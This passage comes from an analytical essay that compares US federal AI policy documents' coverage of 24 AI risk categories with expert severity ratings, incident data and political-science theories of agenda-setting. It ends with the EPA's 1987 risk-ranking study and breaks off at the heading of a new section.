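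The exact order is less certain than the decimals make it seem. If the model had rated four of the 17 documents on toxic content too highly, that harm's depth would fall from 45 to 34 percent and its rank from first to eighth. The entire 5 percent for concentration of power comes from a single document.

Classification errors might also partly explain the low depth of competitive dynamics. The subdomain covers competition that pushes developers or states to release unsafe systems. Federal documents often treat AI as a contest with other countries, and a model could misclassify a call to win that contest as a warning about its dangers. This confusion, similar to the one with governance failure, would add mostly brief mentions, raising breadth and lowering depth. If a third of the 210 minimal mentions were such errors, removing them would lower breadth from 37 to 26 percent and raise depth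 from 16 to 23 percent. Hung and colleagues do not adjust their counts for classification errors, so the size of the effect is unknown.

They suggest that coverage is low at the bottom of the table because questions about who gains and who loses from AI are hard to agree on, and because multi-agent risks are new and technically difficult. They also suggest that harms with an established regulatory category, such as privacy and system security, tend to be mentioned more and treated in more operational detail. Their figures support the claim about mentions better than the claim about detail, since both of those subdomains have below-median depth.

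### What counts as a document

AGORA splits large, mixed laws into their separate AI provisions and counts each provision as a document. The main example is the National Defense Authorization Act, an annual law that sets policy and authorizes spending for the military. The Emerging Technology Observatory's *Exploring AI legislation in Congress with AGORA* analyzes 147 documents that Congress enacted between January 2020 and March 2025. Of these, 111 come from the defense acts and the other 36 come from 19 laws.

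The splitting gives heavy weight to military concerns. Of the 684 federal documents, 415 mention national security, which probably contributes to the high count for security flaws. The splitting also counts very small provisions the same as major ones. Hung and colleagues cite a section of a flood-monitoring law on hydrology fellowships that names AI as a possible research priority. This section counts as much in the percentages as a major executive order.

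Human annotators tagged the 147 enacted documents, so their tags can serve as a partial check on the language model's results. The Emerging Technology Observatory found that the most common risk-related themes were security, reliability and safety, in that order. Security and reliability match the top of the federal table if governance failure is excluded. AGORA's themes do not correspond exactly to the 24 subdomains, but the human tags and the model's results show the same broad pattern.

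The same analysis suggests how enacted law addresses these risks. Most of the 147 provisions commission studies, assess impacts, fund activities, bring people together or call for further policy documents, and very few set performance requirements for AI systems. More documents proposed strategies of these kinds than mentioned any risk or harm.

Many documents in the larger count never took effect or are no longer in effect. The MIT AI Risk Initiative classified most of AGORA as "hard law", meaning texts written to be legally binding. Of these, 43 percent were enacted, 46 percent were defunct, and the rest were proposals. Breadth therefore measures what federal officials and members of Congress wrote about, including in bills that failed. It does not show what companies are legally required to do. This makes it useful for studying attention, since even a failed bill took somebody's time,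 but it could be badly misleading in a study of legal protection.

The count can also understate legal coverage, because it excludes general law. Discrimination has a breadth of 13 percent, but that figure omits the Civil Rights Act and every other older statute that a victim of a biased hiring system might rely on. Finance and health care also have extensive rules that never mention AI. Older law is less likely to cover multi-agent risks, because few of the legislators who wrote it had reason to consider AI systems colluding with one another.

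### Counts from other jurisdictions

No count seems to apply the same 24 subdomains to a comparable archive of European or Chinese documents. The closest alternative is *AI Risk Categorization Decoded (AIR 2024)* (2024), which maps company policies and the rules of the EU, the United States and China onto a taxonomy of 45 mid-level categories. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation and AI Act together mention 23 of the 45. The AI Act sets mandatory requirements for only seven, and many of the others appear in recitals, the nonbinding passages that explain a law's aims.

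The European drop from 23 to 7 resembles the difference between breadth and depth in the American documents, but the European figures count categories across two laws, while Hung and colleagues count documents. The seven also exclude duties under the data protection regulation, which is itself binding. The European count dates from June 2024, before the 2026 amendments.

Chinese rules in that comparison were often more detailed than European or American ones and covered harms that the others did not. According to *AIR-Bench 2024* (2024), a safety test based on the same taxonomy, only China's rules included disruption of social order. The 2023 US executive order, which President Trump has since rescinded, included worker displacement as a distinct category. Of the 684 federal documents, 36 mention inequality or worse jobs, and 7 cover them well.

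Siddiqui, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) coded 44 government and company documents line by line in their original languages for *Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance*, using an adapted version of AGORA's taxonomy. They found at least moderate overlap between the United States and China on every major category of risk except privacy. *AIR-Bench 2024*, however, lists privacy among the categories that the EU, the United States and China share. Both results can be right, because governments may mean different things by privacy. A breadth count would record only that both governments had mentioned privacy. Siddiqui and colleagues rated how closely the two countries' positions matched, so their study cannot show which harms either country mentions most.

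*Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) covers more places but counts legal duties, such as risk assessment and incident reporting, instead of harms. It reports that, among laws applying across sectors, only the EU's were binding in all four areas it examined. Japan and Kenya had instruments in every area but no binding law in any, so a simple tally of topics would make all three look equally thorough.

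Only one of these counts, from the single-author paper *Most AI Governance Doesn't Govern* (Franklin, 2026), scores harms across a mixed international set of documents. Franklin scored 21 laws, declarations and company policies on 29 risks, from 0 for no mention to 3 for specific provisions with enforcement. The average was 0.64. Economic risks scored lowest, at 0.30, followed by risks to individuals and society, at 0.35. Alignment and control scored highest, at 1.04. By contrast, only 6 percent of US federal documents mention conflicting goals, a subdomain that overlaps with alignment and control.

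Franklin chose the 21 documents partly for their relevance to the most advanced AI, which probably explains the high score for alignment. The low score for economic risks is more informative because it is consistent with the federal count, even though the two sets of documents were selected very differently. This suggests that AGORA's many defense provisions are not the only reason for the thin coverage of economic harms, though one person's scores for 21 documents are limited evidence.

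## Comparing coverage with estimates of severity

To judge whether a harm is neglected, we need an estimate of its severity as well as a count of documents. Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed 272 experts about the severity of the 24 subdomains in the MIT taxonomy, so severity and federal coverage can be compared for each harm. They ran a Delphi study, in which experts answer anonymously over several rounds and see one another's answers and reasons between rounds.

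### How the experts rated harm

The three rounds took place in September, October and November 2025. Before the second and third rounds, the team showed the experts how the group had answered, with written comments and summaries of those comments, and the experts could revise their ratings. Of the 272 participants, 214 completed all three rounds.

Participants needed at least two years in a relevant job or three substantive contributions to research on AI governance and risk. They came from 37 countries, but 79 percent were from Europe or North America. Just over two thirds worked for universities or other research organizations, and nine worked for companies that build the most advanced AI.

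Each expert rated the severity of only the subdomains they said they knew. For each subdomain, they divided 100 points among five levels of harm, according to how likely they thought each level was by 2030. The levels covered ten kinds of harm, and the table shows three of those kinds.

| Level | Physical harm | Financial loss | Democratic norms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Negligible | Minor injuries at most | Under $10,000 | Minor violations at most |
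| 2. Minor | Worse injuries, no deaths | $10,000 to $1 million | Election interference |
| 3. Substantial | 1 to 99 casualties | $1 million to $100 million | Systematic voter suppression |
| 4. Severe | Up to 1 million deaths | $100 million to $10 billion | Authoritarian takeover |
| 5. Catastrophic | Over 1 million deaths | $100 billion or more | Global democratic collapse |

The other seven kinds were damage to infrastructure, damage to property, environmental damage, toxic content, differential treatment, violations of human and civil rights, and loss of privacy. MIT FutureTech, the research group behind the survey, told experts that if a risk could cause several kinds of harm, they should use the highest level that applied.

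In MIT FutureTech's *Severity × Likelihood*, each expert's severity score is an average of the harm levels, weighted by the points the expert gave each level. One expert on discrimination, for example, gave 70 points to substantial harm (level 3) and 30 to severe harm (level 4), for a score of 0.70 × 3 + 0.30 × 4 = 3.3. A subdomain's mean severity is the average score across everyone who rated it.

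The experts did this for two scenarios. In "business as usual", organizations and governments keep their current practices and add no measures against AI risks. In "pragmatic mitigations", they make cost-effective efforts to reduce those risks. Saeri and colleagues kept the second description short to avoid steering the answers, and they acknowledge that experts may have had different policies in mind.

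The mean score differs from expected damage because it treats the steps on the scale as equal. An expert who is certain that a risk will kill a few dozen people gives it a 3. An expert who sees a 50% chance of negligible harm and a 50% chance of more than a million deaths also gives it a 3 (0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 5), although the expected toll is over 500,000. The probability of a catastrophe is therefore worth reporting alongside the mean.

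### The five harms with the highest scores

The table compares the five highest scores under business as usual with Hung and colleagues' counts of federal documents and the share of frameworks in the AI Risk Repository that mention each harm.

| Harm | Mean severity | Chance of catastrophe by 2030 (95% interval) | Federal documents, of 684 | With good coverage | Expert frameworks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
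| Dangerous capabilities | 3.49 | 21.5% (16.9–26.4) | 123 | 40 | 26% |
| Races between developers or states | 3.49 | 16.6% (12.0–21.6) | 251 | 41 | 21% |
| Cyberattacks, weapons and mass harm | 3.49 | 21.0% (15.1–27.5) | 112 | 48 | 60% |
| Concentration of power and benefits | 3.47 | 18.0% (12.1–24.8) | 21 | 1 | 41% |
| False or misleading information | 3.44 | 12.8% (8.9–18.1) | 91 | 25 | 37% |

The rows match harms by name instead of by number. If the language model that coded the federal documents used the swapped definitions in Hung and colleagues' appendix, cyberattacks and weapons would have 160 mentions instead of 112.

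The five harms average 120 mentions each in federal documents, only slightly more than the average of 104 for the remaining subdomains. The second average leaves out governance failure, which has an unreliable count, and AI welfare, which has no usable severity rating. Federal documents do not treat the five in more detail either. About 26 percent of their mentions come with good coverage, compared with 30 percent for the rest. The small lead in mentions also depends on the doubtful count for races between developers. If a third of the brief mentions of races were mistakes, the average for the five would fall to 106.

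A rank correlation across all the subdomains would be a better test than comparing five rows. But Saeri and colleagues give numerical mean scores only for the top five and show the rest in charts, and a correlation among five nearly equal scores would be meaningless.

Four of the five harms rank between fourth and eleventh out of 24 by number of federal mentions, but concentration of power ranks twenty-first, a large exception that the averages also obscure.

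### Concentration of power compared with races

The experts gave concentration of power and races between developers almost the same ratings, 3.47 and 3.49 for severity and 18.0 and 16.6 percent for the chance of catastrophe. Yet twelve times as many federal documents mention races as mention concentration of power. Among the Repository's frameworks, about twice as many mention concentration of power as mention races.

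Severity can't explain both patterns. If it determined coverage, the two harms would get about the same amount in each collection. The difference must come from something else about the harms or about the people writing the documents. Members of Congress and federal officials have reasons to write about competition with China that an academic writing a taxonomy may not share.

The federal count may be low because the model missed relevant documents. If it missed half of them, the true count would be 42, still less than half the count for false information.

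Six times as many federal documents mention dangerous capabilities as mention concentrated power, and the difference in how much mitigation could reduce the two risks looks far too small to explain this. The experts put the chance of catastrophe from concentrated power at 18 percent under business as usual and 11 percent with pragmatic mitigations, a fall of about two fifths. For dangerous capabilities, the chance fell from 21.5 to 12 percent, only a slightly larger relative drop. One expert, however, called power centralization "perhaps the most stubbornly persistent risk", because the companies that build AI are often best placed to capture its benefits.

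The most plausible defense is that other law already applies. Saeri and colleagues suggest that competition policy and labor protections are better suited to this kind of problem than companies' safety teams. The count of 21 does not include any protection from general antitrust law. The extent of that protection is uncertain because the subdomain is not limited to market power or to companies. The pair is therefore close to a real test for neglect, except that the legal status of the two harms may differ.

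### Which harms stay dangerous after mitigation

Under business as usual, the experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10 percent chance of causing a catastrophe by 2030. With pragmatic mitigations, five stayed above 10 percent. The table also includes two other risks for which Saeri and colleagues report figures.

| Harm | Chance of catastrophe with mitigations | Federal documents | With good coverage |
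|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 12% | 123 | 40 |
| Cyberattacks, weapons and mass harm | 12% | 112 | 48 |
| Environmental harm | 12% | 38 | 2 |
| Inequality and worse jobs | 11% | 36 | 7 |
| Concentration of power and benefits | 11% | 21 | 1 |
| AI pursuing goals that conflict with human ones | 9% | 38 | 10 |
| Races between developers or states | 7% | 251 | 41 |

On this measure, environmental harm and inequality are exceptions as well as concentration of power. All three are among the harms that worry experts most after mitigation, but federal documents hardly cover them. Together they have ten instances of good coverage and 95 mentions, which is fewer mentions than dangerous capabilities has alone. Races between developers have the most mentions in the table and the lowest chance of catastrophe after mitigation.

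The high figure for environmental harm needs some caution because only 34 experts rated it, the smallest group for any subdomain. Experts were also supposed to use the highest level that applied, so one who expected $100 billion in financial losses could call the outcome catastrophic without expecting the "continental-scale devastation" that the scale describes for environmental damage.

Conflicting goals would also rank higher if harms were ranked by the chance of catastrophe instead of mean severity. Under business as usual, the experts put that chance at about 17 percent for conflicting goals and 12.8 percent for false information, although false information has the higher mean. Federal documents mention false information more than twice as often as conflicting goals. Whether these documents neglect conflicting goals therefore depends partly on how much weight the reader gives to the worst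 outcomes.

The second scenario is also an imperfect measure of tractability. The drops were largest for risks that started high, and Saeri and colleagues note that those risks had more room to fall. They did not ask which measures would work or what those measures would cost.

### How far to trust the ratings

The five highest-ranked harms are nearly tied, with means that differ by 0.05 on a scale from 1 to 5. Their intervals for the chance of catastrophe are each about ten percentage points wide, and all five include the range from 17 to 18 percent. Any of the five could plausibly be the most severe, and a different panel might have put another harm in fifth place.

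This matters less for the large gaps in coverage. Excluding AI welfare, federal mentions range from 9 to 332, a factor of 37. The chance of catastrophe under business as usual ranges from at least 5 percent to 21.5 percent, a factor of about four at most. Small errors in the ratings would not make the two ranges match. But the top level of the scale has no upper limit, so one catastrophe could be a thousand times worse than another, and expected damage may vary much more than these percentages.

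A more serious problem is that the experts rated only their own fields, in groups ranging from 34 people for environmental harm to 163 for lack of transparency. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that people may be especially worried about the subject they work on. The ratings are meant to show whether certain research communities are focusing on the right harms, but they come from members of those same communities.

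If every group exaggerated equally, the order of the harms would still be right, but they may not have. Someone who thinks that AI systems will never pursue goals of their own has little reason to specialize in that risk, while an engineer may study transparency as a technical problem without thinking that a lack of it is very dangerous. The group specializing in AI goals would then contain fewer skeptics than the transparency group, though it did contain some. One participant commented that AI tools are not yet advanced enough to create their own goals.

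The panel may also be too pessimistic overall. Saeri and colleagues cite research showing that specialists often give extreme outcomes much higher probabilities than forecasters with good track records. Forecasting tournaments produced estimates of 0.01 to 0.35 percent for a catastrophe by 2030, but they used stricter definitions, such as 800 million deaths instead of 1 million. Saeri and colleagues consider their results consistent with forecasting platforms to within a factor of ten. That level of agreement is enough to support the claim that experts are worried, but a factor of ten is much larger than the differences between the harms in either table.

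Adding up the separate percentages also doesn't give the total risk. If 18 risks each had an independent 10 percent chance of causing a catastrophe, the chance of at least one would be 1 − 0.9¹⁸, or 85 percent. Saeri and colleagues warn against combining the estimates this way because catastrophic outcomes are probably correlated. Overlap between the categories could also make one attack count twice.

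The scale requires comparisons that few people would agree on. A global authoritarian regime that could never be removed is on the same level as a million deaths, though Saeri and colleagues concede that it might belong much higher. If so, the ratings understate the severity of concentrated power, one of the most likely routes to such a regime. The researchers also raised the financial threshold for catastrophe from $10 billion to $100 billion after a pilot test, because estimates of existing damage exceeded the lower figure. That left losses between the two figures without a level.

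Experts may not have been estimating the same quantity. One participant asked whether harm from AI meant all the harm that occurs or only the difference from a world without AI. The choice could greatly change estimates for discrimination. A biased hiring system might harm thousands of applicants, but it would add little harm if it replaced equally biased managers.

Finally, the federal documents and the expert ratings cover different periods and places. The documents go back to 2020, and the ratings are projections to 2030. A bill written in 2021 could not reflect what experts believed in late 2025. The experts also rated harm worldwide, while Congress and federal agencies are mainly responsible for the United States.

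### Harms that the scale leaves out

The severity ratings cannot show whether the very low coverage of AI welfare is neglect, because none of the ten kinds of harm on the scale includes harm to an AI system.

The survey asked experts to rate AI welfare using the column for human and civil rights, adjusted "for AI systems where appropriate". Forty-eight people claimed expertise in the subject, and several wrote that their ratings reflected uncertainty about the question more than a view of how much the risk matters. Some were also unsure whether they were rating harm to AI systems or to humans. Saeri and colleagues left AI welfare out of their main charts and caution against treating its low ratings as a judgment that it is unimportant.

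Better wording would solve only part of this problem. To estimate the severity of harm to AI systems, an expert has to judge whether such systems can suffer, how many there will be and how their suffering compares with a human's. People who agree on exactly how a system works may still disagree on all three.

Harm to animals would have been easier to include, but the scale has no column for it, and Saeri and colleagues say their study probably undercounts such harm. In this case, the taxonomy's omission of animals carried over into the measure used to judge coverage. The same could happen with any harm that frameworks overlook, because the survey took its list of risks from the AI Risk Repository.

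### Sectors that experts consider vulnerable

Hung and colleagues used the same survey to examine whether federal documents about a harm mention the parts of the economy most vulnerable to it, rather than whether severe harms get more coverage. For each risk, the experts had rated the vulnerability of 14 sectors from 1 (not at all vulnerable) to 5 (extremely vulnerable).

Hung and colleagues first converted the median rating, *v*, to a scale from 0 to 1. From this they subtracted the sector's share of the documents about the risk:

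attention divergence = (*v* − 1)/4 − (documents mentioning both the risk and the sector)/(documents mentioning the risk)

The finance and insurance sector, for example, has a rating of 5 for fraud, which converts to 1. Only 20 percent of the federal documents that mention fraud also mention finance, so the divergence is 1 − 0.20 = 0.80. A negative result would mean that a sector gets more attention than its vulnerability suggests.

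To get one score for a sector, they squared its 24 divergences, averaged the squares and took the square root:

sector score = √[(1/24) × Σ(attention divergence)²]

Squaring gives extra weight to large gaps. A sector with gaps of 0.8 and 0 on two risks would score 0.57, while one with gaps of 0.4 on both would score 0.40. But squaring also removes the minus signs, so too much attention raises the score just as too little does. This probably makes little difference, because most of the gaps are positive.

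Finance has the highest score. The experts rated it extremely vulnerable to 17 of the 24 risks, but it appears in fewer than 30 percent of the federal documents on any of the seven risk domains. Public administration appears in more than half of the documents in every domain, although its median vulnerability is above 4 for only three risks.

A second version of the score also accounts for how detailed the coverage is. It replaces the sector's share, *S*, with √(*S* × *D*′), where *D*′ = 0.1 + 0.9*D* and *D* is the proportion of documents mentioning both the risk and the sector that give good coverage. The 0.1 ensures that brief mentions still count. Of the federal documents that mention finance, 39 percent cover it well. If the same proportion applied to documents mentioning both fraud and finance, *D*′ would be about 0.45, the combined coverage value √(0.20 × 0.45) = 0.30, and the divergence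 0.70. Finance and health care score highest on this version.

Banks, insurers and hospitals already face extensive regulation that the archive leaves out. Hung and colleagues acknowledge this but argue that general rules may not fully address some problems that AI brings, such as opaque decisions and the manipulation of algorithms. Their data cannot show whether existing rules are enough, which would take a study of how existing financial law applies to particular AI harms.

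The formula also requires more mentions than any sensible body of law would contain. A middling rating of 3 for a sector converts to 0.5, so half of the documents about a risk would have to mention that sector to bring the divergence to zero. Hung and colleagues say that complete coverage is not the goal and that the scores can only rank sectors against one another.

Even the ranking depends on the mix of documents. Few of the archive's many defense provisions are relevant to banks. Suppose 100 documents discuss a risk, 60 of them military, and 20 of the 40 civilian ones mention finance. The formula gives finance a share of 20 percent, even though half of the civilian documents mention it.

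The fraud example is also weak because the language model may have used the swapped definitions. If it did, the documents it filed under fraud are about weapons and cyberattacks, which would explain why only a fifth of them mention finance.

A document can also protect a sector without naming it. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, a summary of the survey, suggests that many sectors face overlapping risks as AI becomes part of important decisions. A general rule on security testing would then help a bank as much as a hospital. Hung and colleagues' scores would count the rule against both.

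The main version of the scores includes vulnerability ratings for AI welfare that Saeri and colleagues considered too unreliable to show in their own charts, but excluding AI welfare from the calculation changes little. The Commonwealth Bank of Australia funded the survey and reviewed its design, but Saeri and colleagues say it did not influence the data collection, analysis or reporting.

The finance result is best read as a sign that coverage in AI-specific documents does not match vulnerability. It is weak evidence of neglect, because finance is one of the sectors where other law is most likely to cover what those documents leave out. That explanation is much less convincing for a harm with no regulator of its own.

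### Recorded incidents and public concern

Recorded incidents show harm that has already happened, so they do not depend on forecasts. The best-known source is the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports about harm involving AI. In *A Global Perspective on AI Incident Management*, a presentation to NIST, Thompson shows incidents from the database sorted by the MIT taxonomy and says that their number is growing rapidly. He also warns that most harmful AI incidents go unreported.

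Underreporting matters more because it is unlikely to affect every harm equally. A fake video of a politician is public from the start, while a person denied a loan by a biased system may never learn that AI was involved. Thompson asks how incident reporting can move beyond voluntary disclosures and media stories, which suggests that incident counts partly measure what companies admit and what journalists find interesting.

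Some harms produce almost no incidents. Power can become concentrated and jobs can get worse over many years without any event that a database could record. A catastrophe that has never happened has an incident count of zero, whether its probability is one in five or one in a billion. Ranking harms by incident count would therefore tend to place fraud, discrimination and unreliable systems above most of the harms that the experts ranked highest. Incident counts are good for checking claims about present harm but not claims about the future.

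Surveys of the public would add the views of people who had little voice in the expert panel. The experts judged that users and other people affected by AI were highly or extremely vulnerable to nearly all the risks, while companies that supply computing power and data were mostly minimally vulnerable. People who live with a harm may notice effects that specialists miss. But news coverage also affects public concern, and few people have reason to know about AI systems colluding with one another, so a poll is better evidence of what people want their governments to address than of how much damage each harm will do.

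### What the experts said they worried about

Saeri and colleagues asked the panel one question that partly avoids the problem of specialists rating their own fields. Every expert saw all 24 risks and could choose up to three that concerned them most over the next five years. If everyone had chosen three at random, about 12.5 percent of experts would have chosen each risk.

Weapons and cyberattacks came first (26.8 percent), followed by concentration of power (23.5 percent) and mass disinformation and surveillance (22.1 percent). Loss of a shared picture of reality and dangerous capabilities each received 21.6 percent. No risk came close to a majority, and the top five were within about five points of each other.

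Concentration of power also ranks high among experts from every field, so its high severity rating is harder to dismiss as the worry of a few specialists. It is the only harm near the top of both lists that has very low federal coverage.

Loss of a shared picture of reality is a new candidate for neglect. It ties for fourth among the experts' concerns but appears in only 16 percent of frameworks and 6 percent of federal documents. But it is not among the five most severe harms, so whether it counts as neglected depends on whether the question about concern or the one about severity is the better measure. Its coverage may also be low partly because coders placed similar material under false information or mass disinformation, which are both more common.

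The rankings from the two questions differ most clearly for overreliance, which includes emotional dependence on AI systems and trusting them in situations where they are unsafe. It ranks eighth among the experts' concerns but twentieth by severity. It ranks fourteenth in the federal documents, with 82 mentions, so its coverage looks somewhat low relative to the experts' concern but high relative to its severity.

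Saeri and colleagues offer two explanations. Risks outside people's own fields may come to mind because they are prominent, or experts may care about effects that the severity scale does not capture. The definition of overreliance supports the second explanation. It mentions emotional dependence, loss of autonomy and weaker social ties, but none of the ten kinds of harm on the scale clearly covers loneliness or the gradual loss of a skill. An expert who thought that millions of people would become unhealthily attached to chatbots would have had trouble choosing a severity level for that harm, unless it also led to deaths or financial losses.

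## What research on agenda-setting predicts

Political scientists and sociologists have studied mismatches between attention and severity in fields other than AI since the 1960s. They call the process by which some problems and not others get attention from people who can act on them agenda-setting. They developed their theories mostly for legislatures, newspapers and campaigns, but people who write risk frameworks also have to choose among more problems than they can treat fully.

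### Problems that arrive with solutions

The most widely used theory comes from the political scientist John Kingdon, who interviewed people working on US health and transportation policy for *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984). DeLeo, Zohlnhöfer and Zahariadis describe it as an account of how governments act under ambiguity, when people can think about the same problem in more than one way. Kingdon divides policymaking into three streams that run largely independently:

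- in the problem stream, a statistic, an accident or complaints about an existing program persuade people that a condition needs attention;
- in the policy stream, specialists draft and revise proposals, often years before anyone in power wants them;
- in the politics stream, elections, the public mood and organized groups change what officials are willing to do.

Major change becomes likely when the three come together in a brief "policy window". Kingdon gives much of the credit to policy entrepreneurs, people who keep a favorite solution ready and wait for a problem to attach it to. Cairney and Zahariadis (2016) explain that the solution usually has to come first because attention often moves to another problem before anyone can work out a response from scratch, and most windows close unused.

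Naming a harm in a framework takes only a sentence, but setting out measures against it usually requires an existing proposal. Kingdon's theory therefore predicts high breadth and low depth for alarming problems that have no ready solution. Races between developers fit this pattern in the federal documents. But a researcher can describe almost any outcome afterward as three streams that met or failed to meet. A proper test would require listing the available solutions first and then checking which harms received detailed treatment.

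### Long stability and sudden change

In *Agendas and Instability in American Politics* (1993), Frank Baumgartner and Bryan Jones try to explain why most policies hardly change for years and then change a great deal at once. They call this pattern punctuated equilibrium, a term from evolutionary biology.

Congress can't follow every subject, so it leaves most of them to small groups of specialists, such as an agency, the committee that oversees it and the industry it regulates. The group keeps control as long as outsiders accept its view of the subject. Such a group controlled American nuclear policy in the 1950s, when most people associated nuclear power with progress and cheap electricity. Critics later drew attention to accidents and waste, and took their case to courts, state governments and other congressional committees. Each new participant attracted more, and the specialists lost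 control. This process was well under way before the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island.

In later work, Jones and Baumgartner compared yearly changes in US government spending with a bell curve. If officials responded in proportion to many small, independent pieces of news, the changes should roughly follow that curve. The actual budgets had far more tiny changes and more huge ones than the curve predicts, and fewer moderate ones. Officials seem to ignore most signals until pressure builds, then make a large correction.

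This theory predicts that most entries in a list of harms will stay the same from one edition to the next, and that an occasional revision will change a lot. The steady percentages in the AI Risk Repository can't confirm the prediction, because its editions overlap. Yearly counts of new documents, or successive versions of one company's policy, would be better evidence. The theory is much less useful for predicting which harm will gain attention next.

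### Competition for limited space

Hilgartner and Bosk (1988), in *The Rise and Fall of Social Problems*, treat public attention as a scarce resource. Each arena where people discuss problems, such as a newspaper or a congressional committee, has a limited "carrying capacity", so problems and their promoters compete for space. A problem needs sustained drama to keep its place, and success in one arena improves its chances in others.

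Problems end up in a hierarchy, according to a passage from Geels and Penna (2015) quoted in Hudson's *Celebrity status*. A few reach celebrity status, a larger number get some attention because professionals and activists keep them alive, and most stay on the margins. Global warming moved up quickly. Scientists' warnings attracted little public attention until the extraordinary heat and drought of the summer of 1988.

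Adding a row to a database of AI harms takes almost no effort, as when the AI Risk Repository added multi-agent risks. A company that adds a category to its safety policy commits itself to tests and safeguards, so it has a reason to keep the list short. Competition among harms for inclusion should therefore be strongest in company policies. In any kind of document, competition should affect how thoroughly harms are covered more than how many are listed, because detailed coverage takes more of the writers' time. Gradual harms, such as a slow loss of skills, should get less attention than equally severe harms that produce dramatic events.

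### Issues that never reach the agenda

Some grievances never get to compete for attention. *Decisions and Nondecisions* (Bachrach and Baratz, 1963) argues that researchers who study only open decisions miss part of how power works, because powerful groups can also influence which questions come up, by "limiting the scope of actual decision-making to 'safe' issues". They do this through a community's values, customs and procedures, sometimes without intending to.

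One example comes from Vidich and Bensman's study of a small American town they called Springdale. Its school administrators had serious complaints, but they kept quiet because they knew that rural values prevailed in the town, that few of its leaders were professionals, and that it settled every issue by unanimous vote. As a result, the town's leaders never had to reject the complaints.

In reply to the objection that no one can observe an event that did not happen, Bachrach and Baratz argue that a researcher can observe the complaint and the rules or attitudes that discourage people from raising it. This standard is hard to meet, because the writers of a framework that omits a harm may have feared somebody's reaction or may not have thought of the harm. To tell these apart, a researcher needs to find people who knew about the harm and had a reason not to mention it.

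The search is harder when people anticipate how others will react. A president who sends Congress only the bills it is likely to pass will have an excellent record, but Bachrach and Baratz point out that the record does not show power over Congress. Similarly, a drafter who expects a sponsor to strike out a passage may never write it, so even the early drafts contain no trace of the conflict. The theory predicts that harms whose remedies would threaten powerful organizations will appear more often in documents by outsiders than in documents by those organizations or by people who depend on them.

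### Gatekeepers among campaigners

Advocacy groups also neglect some issues. Carpenter (2011), in *Vetting the Advocacy Agenda*, asked why campaigners have won bans on some weapons while at least as many comparable weapons have never faced a campaign. She argues that a few highly connected organizations act as gatekeepers, because smaller groups look to them when judging which causes are worth joining. Other groups tend to follow when a central organization adopts an issue, but an issue it declines may fail to gain support, whatever its merits.

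For *Explaining the Advocacy Agenda* (2014), Carpenter and colleagues held focus groups with people who work on human security, a field that includes arms control and the protection of civilians. When participants assessed specific issues, they most consistently brought up the issue's features and the relations among organizations in the network. According to a review of Carpenter's book *"Lost" Causes* in E-International Relations, an issue has a better chance of getting attention if it has an obviously vulnerable victim, an obviously guilty perpetrator and a credible solution.

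Fully autonomous weapons followed this path. As World Politics Review's *The Politics of Advocacy* recounts, a group of specialists had raised concerns since 2004, but other advocates virtually ignored them until Human Rights Watch took up the issue in 2012. A coalition launched a campaign for a ban in April 2013.

If this theory is right, many frameworks should add a harm soon after a well-connected organization does, even if the evidence had been available for years. Timing alone would not prove that the organization influenced the others, since they may all have been waiting for good evidence and acted when it appeared.

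### The EPA's comparison of 31 problems

Outside AI, researchers have measured several mismatches between how much attention harms get and how severe they are. The closest parallel to the comparison of AI harms is *Unfinished Business* (1987), a study by the US Environmental Protection Agency. Richard Morgenstern, who directed the office responsible for the study, describes its method and results in *Priority-Setting at the Environmental Protection Agency* (1987).

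About 75 managers and specialists from all the agency's programs spent nine months comparing 31 environmental problems. Four groups separately covered cancer, other health risks, damage to ecosystems, and "welfare" effects such as poor visibility and damage to materials. They ranked the risk that remained under existing controls. No problem ranked high on all four lists, and none ranked low on all four. The table compares some of the results with the agency's effort and with national polls from the time.

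| Problem | Experts' ranking of risk | EPA effort | Public concern |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indoor radon | High for health | Low | Low |
| Other indoor air pollution | High for health | Low | Low |
| Global warming | High for ecosystems and welfare | Low | Low |
| Workers' exposure to chemicals | High for health | Low | Medium |
| Accidental releases of toxic substances | High | Low | High |
| Active hazardous waste sites | Medium or low | High | High |
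| Abandoned hazardous waste sites | Medium or low | High | High |

(The polls asked about radiation other than nuclear power, chemical plant accidents and chemical waste disposal, so some rows match only roughly.)

Morgenstern concludes that the agency's priorities were closer to public opinion than to its own experts' estimates. Accidental releases were an exception, since both the experts and the public ranked them high but the agency did little about them.

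Spending on a low-ranked risk was not necessarily wasteful. Industrial water pollution looked minor partly because earlier programs had reduced it, and those programs might have to continue. Morgenstern thought this argument was weaker for hazardous waste, where risks were low even without much past effort. Some of the problems the EPA did little about were mainly other agencies' responsibility, and it had no clear legal authority over indoor air pollution. The study did not examine how hard each risk would be to reduce, but Morgenstern suspected that money would do more good on the neglected problems, because the first measures against a serious risk are usually the cheapest and most effective.

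The rankings also involved more guesswork than the team had planned. It had reasonably good data on about 30 hazardous air pollutants and little or none on hundreds of others. Those 30 might have been a small part of the problem, or the agency might have studied the worst chemicals first.

Morgenstern's account of the causes includes three of the explanations under consideration for AI. The EPA administered nine major statutes, many with specific goals and deadlines, and Congress did not accept "we were working on something more important" as an excuse for missing one. Established programs had employees and outside supporters who defended them. They also accumulated monitoring data and toxicology that helped justify more spending, while new programs lacked the data to justify theirs. Similarly, some observers thought the agency paid too little attention to ecosystems because it had learned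 to quantify cancer risks but could not quantify ecological risks as well.

Two later reviews emphasized the law. EPA's *Reducing Risk* (1990), a report by the agency's science advisers, found little correlation between the risks different problems posed and the resources the agency gave them. The advisers blamed this partly on the agency's structure, in which each office carried out its own statutes and had no reason to compare its problems with those of other offices. Auditors at the GAO, which examines federal programs for Congress, likewise pointed to a dozen or so environmental statutes with different standards. These are informed judgments about one agency, and the explanations overlap too much to show how much of the mismatch each one accounts for.

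Public and expert priorities overlapped in part. *Comparing perceptions of risk* sets the science advisers' priorities beside a US poll from March 1990, in which 66 percent of people called hazardous waste sites very serious, compared with 17 percent for radon. But 60 percent said the same about the ozone layer, which was also an expert priority. For climate change, the figure was 48 percent, though the earlier polls had put global warming in the group of least concern. The polls may have used different questions, so the apparent rise in concern after the summer of 1988 is only suggestive.

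### Research money and the burden of disease

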